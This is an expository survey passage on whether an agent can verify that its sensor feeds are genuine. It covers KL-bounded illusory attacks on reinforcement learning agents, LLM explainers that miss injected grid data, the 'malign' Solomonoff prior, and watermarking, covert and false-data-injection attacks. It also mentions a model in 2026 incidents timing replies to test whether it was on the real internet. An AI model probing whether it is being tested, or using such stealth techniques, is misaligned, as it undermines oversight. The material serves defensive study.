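The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over genuine histories, of the logarithm of the ratio of each history's probability under the genuine channel to its probability under the fake. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. KL is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and the values for independent readings add up. Pinsker's inequality uses KL to bound the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions: TV ≤ √(KL/2).

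*Path Integral Methods for Synthesizing and Preventing Stealthy Attacks* (Patil, Morgenstein et al., 2025) uses this inequality to justify KL as a measure of how well an attacker can hide in a machine's natural disturbances. Suppose each independent reading contributes 0.0001 nats. After 100 readings, KL is 0.01 and TV is at most about 0.071, so even the best test is right at most about 53.5% of the time. After 10,000 readings, which take nearly 14 months at one per hour, KL is 1 and the limit on accuracy is about 85%.

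If a freezer's readings have independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 °C, 0.0001 nats corresponds to a constant error of only about 0.007 °C. The best possible accuracy in that case, calculated exactly, is 52.8% after 100 readings and 76% after 10,000, so the limits are somewhat higher than what a detector can achieve. They also assume that both distributions are known, but an agent rarely knows what a fake source would send.

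From 20,000 readings on, Pinsker's inequality no longer limits the test, because it allows 100% accuracy. Patil and colleagues give a second bound for such cases, under which the rates of false alarms and misses add up to at least ½e^(−KL). After 40,000 readings, the two rates must still total at least about 0.9%, so accuracy is at most 99.5%. For a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing a small, constant error eventually falls exponentially as readings accumulate, so the error can go undetected for a long time but not indefinitely.

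Some errors are much easier to find. Patil and colleagues show that a test on a continuous record can detect with certainty an attacker who changes the size of the random noise instead of shifting its average. The noise is present at every time scale, so even a short continuous record is enough to measure its size. A logger that takes one reading an hour would need a longer record.

### Illusory attacks

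*Illusory Attacks* (Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues, 2024) uses KL to design attacks on reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error to collect reward. The attacker sees the true state of the environment and replaces what the agent observes. Earlier attacks usually limited how much each observation could change. An *ε-illusory attack* instead reduces the agent's reward as far as possible while keeping KL(G‖F) ≤ ε, where G is the distribution of whole histories without the attack and F is the distribution with it. A *perfect illusory attack* changes the observations but has a KL of zero, so no test on the agent's history can detect it.

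In the smallest example, an environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 or state B with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose an action that suits the state. An attacker that always reports the wrong state reduces the agent's average reward from 1 to 0, but the agent then sees A too often. The perfect attack always reports B when the state is A, and reports A half the time when the state is B. The agent still sees A one third of the time, although two thirds of the reports are false. Its average reward falls only to 1/6, so the attacker does less damage to stay hidden.

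They also tested simulated control tasks in which an agent balances a pole on a cart (CartPole), swings up and balances a pendulum (Pendulum), or makes a one-legged or two-legged body run (Hopper and HalfCheetah). In the perfect attack, the attacker first shows the agent a mirror image of the true starting state, which is as probable as the original because the starting states are symmetrically distributed. At each later step, the attacker applies the environment's own rules to the false state and the agent's action, and shows the agent the result. The agent is in effect controlling a simulated source while its commands move the real body.

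The ε-illusory attacks have to be learned. Training alternates between improving the attack and adjusting the weight of a penalty for detectability. The weight rises when the estimated KL exceeds ε and falls when it is below ε. Estimating the KL of whole histories is difficult, so for the four control tasks Franzmeyer and colleagues instead penalized the squared distance between the observation the attacker shows and the one that should have followed from the previous false observation and the agent's action.

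The agent had an anomaly detector set to raise a false alarm in about 3% of normal episodes. The table compares illusory attacks with SA-MDP, an older attack that limits the size of each change but doesn't keep successive observations consistent. SA-MDP and the ε-illusory attack could both change each observation by up to 0.2 on a normalized scale.

| Task | Reward: no attack | Reward: ε-illusory | Reward: perfect | Flagged: no attack | Flagged: SA-MDP | Flagged: ε-illusory | Flagged: perfect |
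|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 500.0 | 11.0 | 30.1 | 3.2% | 100% | 3.7% | 3.1% |
| Pendulum | −189.4 | −980.0 | −1204.8 | 3.2% | 100% | 3.6% | 3.0% |
| HalfCheetah | 2594.6 | −240.6 | 5.9 | 3.1% | 100% | 0% | 2.9% |
| Hopper | 958.1 | −260.9 | 679.2 | 2.8% | 95.6% | 1.6% | 3.1% |

Franzmeyer and colleagues adjusted ε to this detector's sensitivity, so the low detection rates for the learned attacks don't show that other detectors would fail. In HalfCheetah, the detector flagged 3.1% of normal episodes but none of the attacked ones, so a long run without alarms could itself be a sign of an attack. At the normal rate, 100 normal episodes would raise no alarms only about 4% of the time.

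Ten graduate-level students also watched 42 short clips of CartPole and Pendulum and judged whether each showed the same system as an introductory video. They marked as false 34.2% of the clips without an attack, 32.4% of the ε-illusory clips and 81.4% of the SA-MDP clips. The students evidently noticed the crude SA-MDP attacks but not the illusory ones. But the study was too small to rule out a modest ability to tell illusory clips from genuine ones, and the students' judgments weren't very precise, since they rejected about a third of the genuine clips.

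Later work has mostly tried to extend these attacks to images. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that the original method does not scale to images. They instead use an image-generating model to produce consistent sequences of false scenes. In one example, a car is approaching a pedestrian crossing, but the agent sees images in which the car has already passed it. In a driving simulator, an attack of this type cut a standard agent's average reward from 40.3 to 6.2.

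Sun and colleagues' condition for consistency is weaker than a perfect illusory attack's, because each new scene only has to be *possible* after the earlier ones. Faked flips of a fair coin could meet it by landing heads a thousand times in a row, but such a run would still reveal the fake. Sun and colleagues also note that the agent can detect the deception if it sees even one true state before the attack succeeds. *CIVA* (2026), which presents an attack on agents that plan with a learned model of what they will see, includes a version of the illusory attack for comparison. That version keeps each false image close to a predicted one, which makes it harder to notice but does not guarantee that the histories have the right probabilities.

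### A shift close to the normal error

Crude fakes can also pass if nobody runs a suitable test. In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) built an agent that forecasts German electricity demand and adjusts generation. At each hourly step, a language model wrote a sentence explaining the agent's action to a human operator. For ten steps, the researchers added 600 MW to each demand reading, about one and a half times the agent's usual forecast error, which averaged 403 MW.

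The agent's estimate of demand drifted by up to 490 MW, or about 0.9% of the grid's capacity, and recovered within three steps after the false readings stopped. GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini each wrote ten explanations during the attack, and none of the 30 flagged the readings as suspicious. At the last step, GPT-4o described the agent's response as routine.

This tested the models' explanations, not what the readings could reveal. The prompt asked the models to explain the practical implications of the action, "not the math", and didn't ask them to look for errors. Raval and colleagues ran no simple statistical detector for comparison, and they acknowledge that the shift might be too small for any sensible threshold. A rough calculation suggests that it was not. If the normal errors were independent and normally distributed, their standard deviation would be about 505 MW, and ten readings,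 each 600 MW too high, would average nearly four standard errors above a correct forecast. Real errors in hourly demand are probably correlated, and the agent's own forecast moved towards the false readings, so detection would have been harder in practice.

### What the agent believed beforehand

A test gives a verdict, but an agent may instead want to know how probable it is that its feed is fake. By Bayes' theorem, this depends on how probable a fake was to begin with (the *prior*) and on how well each hypothesis predicted the evidence. Suppose the agent gives a 1% prior to a fake feed that is certain to show a particular reading, while a genuine feed would show it half the time. After the reading arrives, the probability of a fake is

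(0.01 × 1) / (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.5) ≈ 0.0198,

or about 2%. The fake hypothesis gains because it guaranteed the evidence, and philosophers have used this result in arguments about scepticism. If seven independent readings in a row each have the same effect, the probability rises to about 56%.

This works only if the hypothesis specified the readings in advance. Suppose instead that the agent sees seven flips of a fair coin and only then thinks of a fake that was certain to produce that sequence. It had no more reason to expect this fake than one that guaranteed any of the other 127 possible sequences. If it divides the 1% prior equally among these 128 fakes, each gets 1/128 of it, which exactly cancels the 128-fold gain from predicting all seven flips. The total probability of a fake stays at 1%.

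Someone who wants to hide a broken freezer compressor will send readings within range, so in-range readings slightly support the hypothesis that they are fake. But if a genuine freezer is in range 99% of the time, each in-range reading multiplies the odds of a fake by only about 1.01. If the fake is perfect, even this small increase disappears, because both hypotheses give every history of readings the same probability. The agent's 1% prior then stays at 1% however long it watches, so its conclusion depends entirely on that prior.

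### Weighing programs by their length

Ray Solomonoff proposed a general way to choose a prior in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference* (1964). In a modern version of *Solomonoff induction*, each hypothesis is a computer program that outputs a stream of data. A program p with a length of |p| bits gets the weight 2^(−|p|), so each extra bit halves it. The total weight of a stream that begins with x is

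M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), over all programs p whose output begins with x.

As data arrive, the agent discards the programs that predicted them incorrectly and uses the weights of the remaining programs to predict the next reading. If two programs have both predicted all the data correctly so far, the ratio of their weights hasn't changed, so one that is ten bits shorter still has 1,024 times the weight of the other.

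A program that lists the readings needs about 8.5 bits for each one, because a live line has 351 in-range values. A program that computes how a freezer warms and cools has to store only the part of each reading that it can't predict, say 3.5 bits. It saves 5 bits per reading, so its weight relative to the list's grows by a factor of 32 with each reading. Even if the list started with an advantage of 10,000 bits, that advantage would be gone after 2,000 readings.

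This rules out the list but not a good simulation. One program might compute a whole world, including its physics, a cold store and a vaccine freezer, and contain directions for finding the agent's input in it. Another might compute only the temperature of a freezer and print it. If both predict every reading equally well, the agent can't use the data to choose between them, so it divides its belief by program length, giving more to the shorter one. For a single column of temperatures, the freezer program could well be shorter, since it needs no directions. A richer stream of news, images and messages would favour the world program, because the same physics and history would help to explain all of it. The result also depends on the programming language, since one with a short built-in command for "freezer" would favour the freezer program.

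Solomonoff proved that this method predicts well in the long run. If a computable process generates the stream, the total expected squared error of the predictions is finite, with an upper bound that depends on the length of the shortest program for that process. An agent can therefore predict its inputs almost perfectly and still assign most of its belief to a program that contains no vaccine.

### Could someone exploit the prior?

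Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *What does the universal prior actually look like?* (2016) that intelligent beings could deliberately exploit such a prior.

1. Some short programs compute entire universes, and intelligent life may evolve in some of them.
2. Its members could work out that agents elsewhere use Solomonoff induction to make important decisions.
3. A program could compute their universe and read its output from some simple, conspicuous place in it. The inhabitants could control what appears there.
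4. They could reproduce the stream that one of these agents receives, so that the program would predict the agent's inputs correctly and keep its weight.
5. At a moment that mattered, they could change the output to influence the agent's decision.

The argument depends on the length of these programs. An honest world program must include directions to one particular agent's input, which might take many bits. The program with the scheming inhabitants needs only directions to a conspicuous place, because the inhabitants work out which agents are worth imitating. If this saves enough bits, their program could have as much weight as the honest one, or more. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) gives a longer version of the argument, and its title gave the problem its usual name.

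One reply is that there are many possible agents to imitate and relatively few simple universes from which to imitate them. Charlie Steiner began with this intuition in *The Solomonoff prior is malign. It's not a big deal.* (2022), but rough estimates of the program lengths convinced him that the prior is malign. These estimates are very uncertain, because nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify a universe or to locate an observer in it.

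Another reply is that simulating a universe whose inhabitants simulate other universes would take an enormous amount of computation. Solomonoff's prior ignores how long a program runs, but Jürgen Schmidhuber's *speed prior* (2002) gives less weight to slow programs, which would count heavily against the inhabitants. It would also count against a program that accurately computes the whole world, however, and might favour a fast simulation of the freezer over both.

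Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Neel Nanda took a more practical approach in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). Their system learns to imitate a person, and asks that person what to do when its leading hypotheses disagree too much. They prove that the questions become rare over time. The questions would limit what a deceptive program could achieve, because it has to depart from the honest program's prediction to mislead the system, and that disagreement would prompt a question. The protection works only while the honest program has enough weight to be among the leading hypotheses and the answers come from the real person.

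No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, since that would require knowing what every possible program eventually outputs. Christiano's argument therefore applies to a real agent only if its approximation of Solomonoff induction can represent universes with intelligent inhabitants, or can reason about them well enough for them to affect its predictions. The argument does not apply to a detector that fits a simple curve to freezer temperatures.

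## Checking a channel by acting and watching the response

An agent that only watches a freezer's readings can mistake a good recording for live data, but a recording can't respond to the agent's actions. If the agent turns up the compressor and the readings continue exactly as they did last week, it has evidence of a replay that it couldn't have gotten by watching alone.

Records of past actions are a poor substitute for this experiment. A thermostat makes the compressor work harder when the freezer is warm, so in a clinic's logs high compressor power goes with high temperatures, even though the compressor cools the freezer. Judea Pearl's notation for causal reasoning keeps the two relationships apart. P(input | action) is the probability of an input on the occasions when the action happened to occur. P(input | do(action)) is its probability when someone sets the action from outside, overriding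 whatever normally determines it. An agent that chooses its action at random sets it in this way, because the temperature then has no influence on the choice. If, for two actions u and u′,

P(input | do(u)) ≠ P(input | do(u′)),

then something downstream of the action drives the input. The inequality does not identify what that something is.

Animals make a related comparison. Erich von Holst and Horst Mittelstaedt proposed in *Das Reafferenzprinzip* (1950) that the nervous system keeps a copy of each movement command and compares it with the sensory signals that follow. They called signals that result from the animal's own movement *reafference*, and those with an outside cause *exafference*. In one experiment, they rotated a fly's head by 180 degrees and fixed it there, so that its surroundings seemed to move the wrong way when it turned. The fly circled continually when it could see stripes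 around it. An agent checking a channel looks for reafference, which an animal mostly needs to discount to notice outside events.

Among the five freezer feeds, the live probe and the simulation pass this test, and the replay fails. The wrong-room feed also fails unless someone has swapped the control wires too, because the agent's command cools one freezer while the probe sits in another. The wrong-scale feed responds, but its readings change 1.8 times as much as they should, and an agent that knows how fast the freezer cools could notice this.

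The test works only if the agent can influence the source. A feed of outdoor temperatures won't respond to the compressor, whether or not the feed is genuine.

### Twenty random switches

One response could be a coincidence, since last week's temperature might happen to fall at the right moment. The agent can rule this out with *challenge and response*, in which it sends an unpredictable signal and checks whether the input changes as expected. Suppose it draws 20 random bits and uses one per hour, running the compressor hard for a 1 and letting it idle for a 0. It then checks whether the temperature fell during each 1 and rose during each 0. An old recording matches all 20 bits with probability 2⁻²⁰, or about one in a million.

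Real readings are noisy, so a live probe might fail such a strict test. If the agent allows up to two mismatches, 211 of the 1,048,576 possible sequences pass, and a recording's chance of passing rises to about one in 5,000.

If a live probe always passes the strict test, a pass would reduce the probability of a replay from a prior of 1% to about one in a hundred million.

The bits must also be secret until the agent uses them, because anyone who knows them in advance can prepare a recording to match. A language-model agent would probably get its random bits from a software tool. The bits would then be an input too, and the person faking the temperatures may also control that tool. The vaccine also warms during every idle hour, so the agent would have to stop the test if too many zeros came in a row.

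### Adding a watermark to the controls

Engineers reduce this disruption by making small random changes all the time instead of large ones during a test. Interest in the method grew after Stuxnet, malware that damaged centrifuges at a uranium enrichment plant in Iran. *Dynamic Watermarking* (Satchidanandan and Kumar, 2016) describes how Stuxnet recorded 21 seconds of sensor values before each attack and played them in a loop while the centrifuges were being damaged.

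Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed a four-step defence in 2009. Liu, Mo and Johansson describe it in *Active Detection against Replay Attack*, their survey of later versions.

1. The controller computes the best command from its readings.
2. It adds a small random number, the *watermark*, with an average of zero.
3. A detector that knows the watermark allows for it when it predicts the next reading and calculates the residual.
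4. Instead of judging each squared and scaled residual separately, the detector adds up these scores over a window of time and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. This is a *chi-squared test*.

A simplified freezer shows why it works. Let x be the difference between the freezer's temperature and its target, and suppose the probe measures x exactly. Each hour,

x[t+1] = a·x[t] + b·u[t] + w[t+1],

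where u is the command to the compressor, w is a random disturbance, and a and b are constants that describe the freezer. The controller sets u = f·x + e, where f is fixed and e is the watermark. With a live feed, the detector subtracts everything it knows and the residual is just w.

In a replay, the readings reflect an old watermark and an old disturbance. The controller calculates f·x from the same numbers as it did when the recording was made, so that part cancels, and the residual is

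w_old + b(e_old − e).

Without a watermark, the residual during a replay would be just w_old, which has the same distribution as a fresh disturbance. With a watermark, the replay raises the residual's variance from σ_w² to σ_w² + 2b²σ_e², where σ_w and σ_e are the standard deviations of the disturbance and the watermark. Liu and colleagues give the general result for systems with many sensors, where the increase is also proportional to the watermark's variance. They add that in some control systems a replay can be detected without a watermark, because the mismatch between the controller's estimate and the recording grows over time.

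Suppose the disturbance has a standard deviation of 0.5 °C and the watermark moves the temperature by the same typical amount. A replay then triples the average score. If the detector adds up a day's 24 hourly scores and accepts false alarms on 1% of days, it catches a replay on about 94% of days. The watermark also doubles the variance of the freezer's real temperature. A weaker watermark would disturb the vaccine less but take longer to reveal a replay.

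Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues, in *Active Detection for Exposing Intelligent Attacks in Control Systems*, studied this trade-off in a simulation of four connected water tanks. They compared watermarks that increased a combined measure of water-level errors and pumping effort by 10% to 100%. In their example of a replay attack, the watermark increased this measure by 30% and the detector had a false alarm rate of 5%. They call the watermark a "cyber-physical nonce", after the random numbers that security protocols use once to show that a message is fresh. They also point out that encryption can't detect someone heating a temperature sensor. A watermark might detect this if the heat weakens the sensor's response to the controls.

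Other schemes aim to improve detection while disturbing the system less. *Delay-Induced Watermarking for Detection of Replay Attacks in Linear Systems* (2024) proposes adding a randomly delayed copy of the controller's own estimate instead of independent noise. In another scheme, from the survey by Liu and colleagues, the watermark is added to the sensor's output and the receiver removes it. This leaves the controls undisturbed, but the sensor must also know the secret.

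### A sensor that invents its readings

A dishonest sensor can invent plausible new readings instead of repeating old ones. Satchidanandan and Kumar consider one that has access to the control rule and the constants a and b. Without a watermark, it can also compute every command, because the controller bases its commands on the readings the sensor supplied. It can therefore simulate a freezer, with random disturbances of the right size, and report the simulated readings instead of the real ones.

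In their defence, *dynamic watermarking*, the actuator (the device that carries out the commands) adds private random numbers e to its commands. It then applies two tests to the reported readings z over a long period, where g is the command that the control rule prescribes:

- the average of (z[t+1] − a·z[t] − b·g[t] − b·e[t])² must equal σ_w²;
- the average of (z[t+1] − a·z[t] − b·g[t])² must equal σ_w² + b²σ_e².

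With the figures used above, σ_w² and b²σ_e² are both 0.25, so the correct averages are 0.25 for the first test and 0.50 for the second. A sensor that reports made-up disturbances with a variance of 0.50 passes the second test but averages 0.75 on the first, because its readings do not contain e. A sensor that reports readings with no disturbance passes the first test by coincidence, because the missing watermark alone gives an average of 0.25, but it fails the second with an average of zero.

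Satchidanandan and Kumar prove that if a sensor passes both tests, the average squared distortion it adds to the disturbances is zero. This holds even if the sensor measures the true temperature, because that temperature reflects the combined effect of the watermark and the natural disturbance. The sensor cannot separate the two, so it can't alter one without damaging the other.

The proof assumes an honest actuator, a secure network and a system with known constants. Its guarantee also covers only the average distortion over unlimited time. A sensor that gave false readings for one weekend, long enough to spoil the vaccine, and accurate ones forever after would have an average distortion of zero. Satchidanandan and Kumar also give tests for finite periods with a chosen rate of false alarms, and a clinic would have to rely on those.

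### Switching off an active sensor

A temperature probe is a passive sensor because it measures heat that is already there. Active sensors, such as radar and ultrasonic range finders, send out energy and measure what comes back, so they can issue a challenge without controlling the source. *Attack Resilience and Recovery using Physical Challenge Response Authentication for Active Sensors* (Shoukry, Martin and colleagues, 2016) presents PyCRA, a scheme in which an active sensor stops transmitting at random moments. The object it measures only reflects energy, so any signal that continues must come from another transmitter.

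An attacker can listen for these silences and stop transmitting too, but no hardware can stop instantly. The sensor's own signal also takes time to fade, so PyCRA predicts the fading signal from a model of the sensor, subtracts it, and averages the squares of what remains. In one example, this average still exceeded the alarm threshold when the attacker's hardware was 15 times faster than the sensor, and the attacker's signal took 2 milliseconds to vanish after the attacker noticed the silence. PyCRA assumes that the attacker has no access to the sensor's hardware or software and has not tampered with the object the sensor measures.

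Later that year, Shin, Son and colleagues reported in *Sampling Race* (2016) that an attacker could bypass PyCRA completely. They built its check into a medical drop counter and defeated it with a cheap microcontroller and a couple of crude electrical components. A digital sensor reads its signal only at separate instants, so an attacker who stops spoofing between readings leaves nothing to detect. An attacker does need time to react, as Shoukry and colleagues argued, but this helps only if the sensor is fast enough to catch the delay. Shin and colleagues concluded that there was then no robust, general defence against spoofing active sensors.

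### When the adversary can work out the answer

All these checks depend on the adversary not learning something in time. Rubio-Hernán, De Cicco and García-Alfaro prove in *Revisiting a Watermark-based Detection Scheme to Handle Cyber-Physical Attacks* (2016) that the chi-squared test can't detect an adversary who knows the watermark exactly. In the simplified freezer, this is because e_old equals e if the fake readings contain the response to the current watermark, so the extra term in the residual disappears.

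In a *covert attack*, the adversary does not need to know the watermark. Smith's *A Decoupled Feedback Structure for Covertly Appropriating Networked Control Systems* (2011) showed how someone who can alter both the commands and the readings could take over a plant without its controller being able to detect it. *Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (2025) describes how the adversary adds a signal to the commands, uses a model of the plant to calculate the signal's effect, and subtracts that effect from the readings.

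Suppose an adversary makes the freezer 10 °C warmer than the agent intends and subtracts 10 °C from every reading. The agent sees −18.2 °C while the vaccine is at −8.2 °C. If the agent tries its random switches, the real freezer responds, and the response appears in the readings at the right time and by the right amount. The feed still depends on the vaccine's temperature, as it does in the wrong-scale case, but the agent doesn't know about the subtraction. The attack evades the test this well when the plant is linear, meaning that the effects of separate commands add up.

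*Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), a survey of the field, notes that a covert attack requires detailed knowledge of the system and the ability to read and replace signals in both directions. If the adversary's model of the system is inaccurate, the attack leaves traces in the readings. But Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues, in *Authentication of cyber-physical systems under learning-based attacks*, consider adversaries who start without a model and learn one during an exploration phase before exploiting it.

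One defence is to keep changing the system so that an adversary's knowledge of it goes out of date. Weerakkody and colleagues attach extra equipment whose behaviour depends on the main process and on a secret random sequence. In their simulation, the detector easily caught an adversary who knew only the sequence's statistical properties, but an adversary who knew the sequence itself changed the water levels undetected. To use this defence, the freezer would need additional devices and sensors, and the agent would need a secret that the adversary does not have.

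Someone who runs a simulated freezer can fool the agent more easily than any of these adversaries, because the simulation receives the agent's commands directly, including the random switches. If the simulation is accurate, its readings will rise and fall as a real freezer's would, whatever sequence the agent chooses. Passing the test therefore rules out an old recording but doesn't change how likely an accurate simulation is relative to a real freezer.

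The same problem arises for agents that check software. Drasar recommends active probing for agents that defend computer networks, but describes an intruder who has taken over some of the *system calls*, which programs use to request information from the operating system. Every probe the agent sends to its own machine uses those calls, so the intruder can answer all of them consistently. Only indirect signs might then reveal the intruder.

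### How long the answer takes

An adversary who can work out the right answer still needs time to do so, and a signal from a distant device needs time to travel. In *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (1993), Stefan Brands and David Chaum used the signal's travel time to check how far away a device is. Suppose a verifier wants to know whether the freezer's logger is nearby.

1. The logger chooses a string of secret bits and *commits* to them, which means that it sends a sealed version that it can open later but not change.
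2. The verifier sends one random bit and starts a timer.
3. The logger immediately combines this bit with its next secret bit, sending 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.
4. The verifier stops the timer when the reply arrives. The two repeat the exchange for each secret bit.
5. The logger opens its commitment and signs a record of all the bits, so that the verifier can check the replies and who sent them.

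No signal travels faster than light, so if the longest round trip took time T and the logger needed at least time p to compute its reply, the logger is at most c(T − p)/2 away, where c is the speed of light. Each microsecond of delay adds about 150 metres to this limit. To seem closer than it is, a logger would have to reply before the verifier's bit arrived, and would guess correctly half the time. Its chance of passing 20 rounds is again about one in a million. A logger can still seem farther away by delaying its replies, so the test gives only an upper limit on its distance.

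Distance bounding is this precise only when the device replies almost instantly. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds over a computer network shows only that the responder is within 3,000 kilometres. If the agent waits an hour for the compressor to cool the vaccine, the speed of light limits the distance to 540 million kilometres, more than three times the distance from the Earth to the Sun. The bound also applies only to the logger that replies, so the verifier can't use it to determine which freezer contains the probe.

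Several verifiers can combine their measurements to check a device's exact position. However, Nishanth Chandran, Vipul Goyal, Ryan Moriarty and Rafail Ostrovsky proved in *Position Based Cryptography* (2009) that colluding adversaries can defeat any such scheme if the honest device differs from them only in its position. The proof covers ordinary digital messages, which adversaries can copy.

In the one-dimensional case, two verifiers stand at opposite ends of a line and time their messages to reach the claimed position together. A device there would have to use both messages to compute its replies. Nobody is at that position, but an adversary stands on each side of it, between it and a verifier. Each adversary copies the nearer verifier's message and forwards it, and it reaches the other adversary just when a reply from the claimed position would have. Each adversary then has both messages,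 computes the reply and sends it to the nearer verifier, so both verifiers receive correct answers on time.

Chandran and colleagues also showed that secure positioning is possible if the verifiers broadcast more information than the adversaries can store. Harry Buhrman and colleagues proved in *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2011) that quantum messages don't guarantee security, even though nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. Adversaries can still cheat if they share enough entangled particles, but the general attack needs an enormous number of them.

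### An agent without a clock

The methods in the last few paragraphs require a verifier that can measure time for itself. A language model computes each token from the tokens before it, and those tokens don't include the time between a command and its result unless software adds it. If the model reads that a reply took 0.4 milliseconds, that number is another input, with its own source and channel. One model in the 2026 incidents timed replies to test whether it was on the real internet, and it also relied on software to measure the times.

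The computer's clock may rely on outside signals. *Time is On My Side* (Zheng and Shan, 2016) describes how a forged radio signal can mislead servers that set the clocks of other computers. But distance bounding needs only a stopwatch in the verifier's own hardware, not the correct date. A robot with such hardware could run the protocol and act on the result directly. An agent that only reads text would have to trust whatever program reported the stopwatch's reading, and the operator of a simulated freezer may have written that program too.

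The operator can also pause the agent. Suppose the correct response to a challenge takes a week to compute. The operator could stop the agent after it sends its command, take the week to compute the response, and resume the agent with that response and a timestamp one second later than the command's. The agent would receive the same tokens as if a real device had answered within a second.

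## Checking one channel against others

An agent can't distinguish a good simulation from a real freezer using a single feed, but it can often consult other sources. If the feed shows "-18.2 °C" while an electricity meter shows that the compressor has used no power since Friday, something is wrong with the feed, the meter or the freezer. If the sources agree, the value of their agreement depends on whether they could have gone wrong separately.

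Suppose that three sources report that the freezer has failed. Each makes this report with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.09 if it is false, so the report is ten times likelier if it is true. If the sources are independent, the probabilities multiply, and the three reports together are

(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9) / (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09) = 1,000

times likelier if the freezer has failed. If two of the sources just copy the third, their reports add nothing and the ratio stays at 10. An agent that started with a 1% belief in a failure should raise it to about 91% if the sources are independent, but only to about 9% if they are copies.

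Independent sources will still usually agree, because they track the same freezer. They count as independent if, given the freezer's actual state, an error in one doesn't make the same error in another more likely. A *common cause* is an upstream factor that makes several inputs agree whether or not they are true. A logger's website, phone app and email alerts have a common cause if all three repeat the reading of one probe. The agent can't discover a common cause by counting how often the inputs agree. It has to know how they are connected, or see what the others report when one is wrong.

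### How many false sensors an agent can tolerate

Control theorists have worked out when an agent can recover the true state of a system without knowing which of its sensors an attacker controls. Their answer uses the idea of an *observable* state. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) defines a state as observable from a set of sensors if no other state would give the same measurements over the period of observation. A car's position and speed are observable from a position sensor, because two successive positions give the speed. They are not observable from a speedometer, because cars travelling at the same speed in different places give the same readings.

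Suppose up to s sensors may report anything. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) proves that the readings determine the state if and only if the state remains observable after removing *any* 2s sensors. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) gives the equivalent condition that any two different states must produce different readings on more than 2s sensors.

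Thermometers that measure the vaccine directly illustrate the factor of two. If there are two, and one reads −18.2 °C and the other −9.0 °C, either could be false. If there are three, of which at most one is false, and they read −18.2, −18.2 and −9.0 °C, the true temperature is −18.2 °C, because −9.0 °C would require two false readings. Finding the true temperature despite one false thermometer therefore requires three in total, so that one is left after removing two.

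The general argument is similar. Suppose two states look the same to all but 2s sensors, split into two groups of s. If one group shows the readings for the first state and the other shows the readings for the second, an agent can't tell which group is false. So no method can guarantee recovery once an attacker controls half the sensors or more.

Two position sensors and a speedometer can't guarantee a car's position if one of them may be false. If the position sensors disagree, the agent may have only the speedometer to decide between them, and speed alone doesn't determine position. Fawzi and colleagues show that for almost all linear systems, the readings determine the state as long as fewer than half the sensors are false and the agent observes for long enough. But "almost all" is a technical term, and systems with a sensor that measures just one quantity, such as a speedometer, can easily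 be exceptions.

To find the false sensors, an agent can look for the smallest set that, if false, would explain all the readings. An exact search becomes impractical as the number of sensors grows, so both papers also offer faster methods.

The theorems assume that the system is linear and known, that the attacker controls a fixed set of sensors, and that the other sensors give exact readings. Real probes have errors, but if at most one of three direct thermometers is false, the middle reading either equals a correct reading or lies between two correct ones, so it is still accurate to ±0.5 °C if the correct probes are.

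The limit on s is a harder assumption to check. Fawzi and colleagues point out that a false "sensor" could also be a sound sensor with a compromised communication link. If two of the three thermometers share a cable, anyone who takes over that cable can falsify both. An agent that assumes at most one is false will then discard the only correct reading.

### False readings that fit together

Many systems have sensors that measure different but related quantities. A power grid's control centre, for example, uses more meters than it needs and checks whether their readings are consistent. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) showed in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* how an attacker can pass this check.

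The centre models the readings as z = Hx + e, where x is the state of the grid, H describes how each meter's reading depends on that state, and e is measurement error. It calculates the best-fitting state x̂ and raises an alarm if the readings are too far from Hx̂, the readings expected in that state. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings, for any c, shifts the estimate by exactly c and leaves the mismatch unchanged, because correct meters would have given the same readings if the state were x + c.

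Suppose the state consists of two numbers, x and y, and that three meters measure x, y and x + y. The true readings are 3, 4 and 7. If an attacker changes them to 4, 4 and 8, the false readings pass every consistency check, because 4 + 4 = 8.

If the attacker changes only the x meter, the readings are 4, 4 and 7. They fail the check, but any one of the meters could be responsible:

| False meter | True x | True y | True x + y |
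|---|---|---|---|
| x | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| y | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| x + y | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The size of the mismatches doesn't help either. With equal weights, the best fit is 3⅔ for x, 3⅔ for y and 7⅓ for their sum, so each reading is off by exactly one third. A fourth meter that measures x − y would resolve the question. It would correctly read −1, and dropping the x meter would then be the only way to make the remaining three readings consistent. This agrees with the theorem about 2s sensors, because any two of the four meters are enough to calculate x and y.

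Liu and colleagues prove that with m meters and n unknown quantities, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always produce false readings that pass the check. In the three-meter example, controlling any two is enough. Real grids have far more meters, but most of them provide little information about any particular quantity. In simulations of a standard test grid with 1,122 meters, an attacker usually needed to control only 10 to shift one quantity by a chosen amount.

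The attack is harder in practice. An attacker needs to know the grid's current configuration, which changes often and is normally available only at control centres. The attacker also has to reach meters that may be in protected places. The analysis uses a simplified linear model of the grid, and experienced operators might notice something odd, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

According to *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo, 2012), an attack is undetectable by any monitor if and only if the system could have produced the same readings in some normal operating condition. An attack that produces the readings 4, 4 and 8 is undetectable because a grid with x = 4 and y = 4 would produce the same readings.

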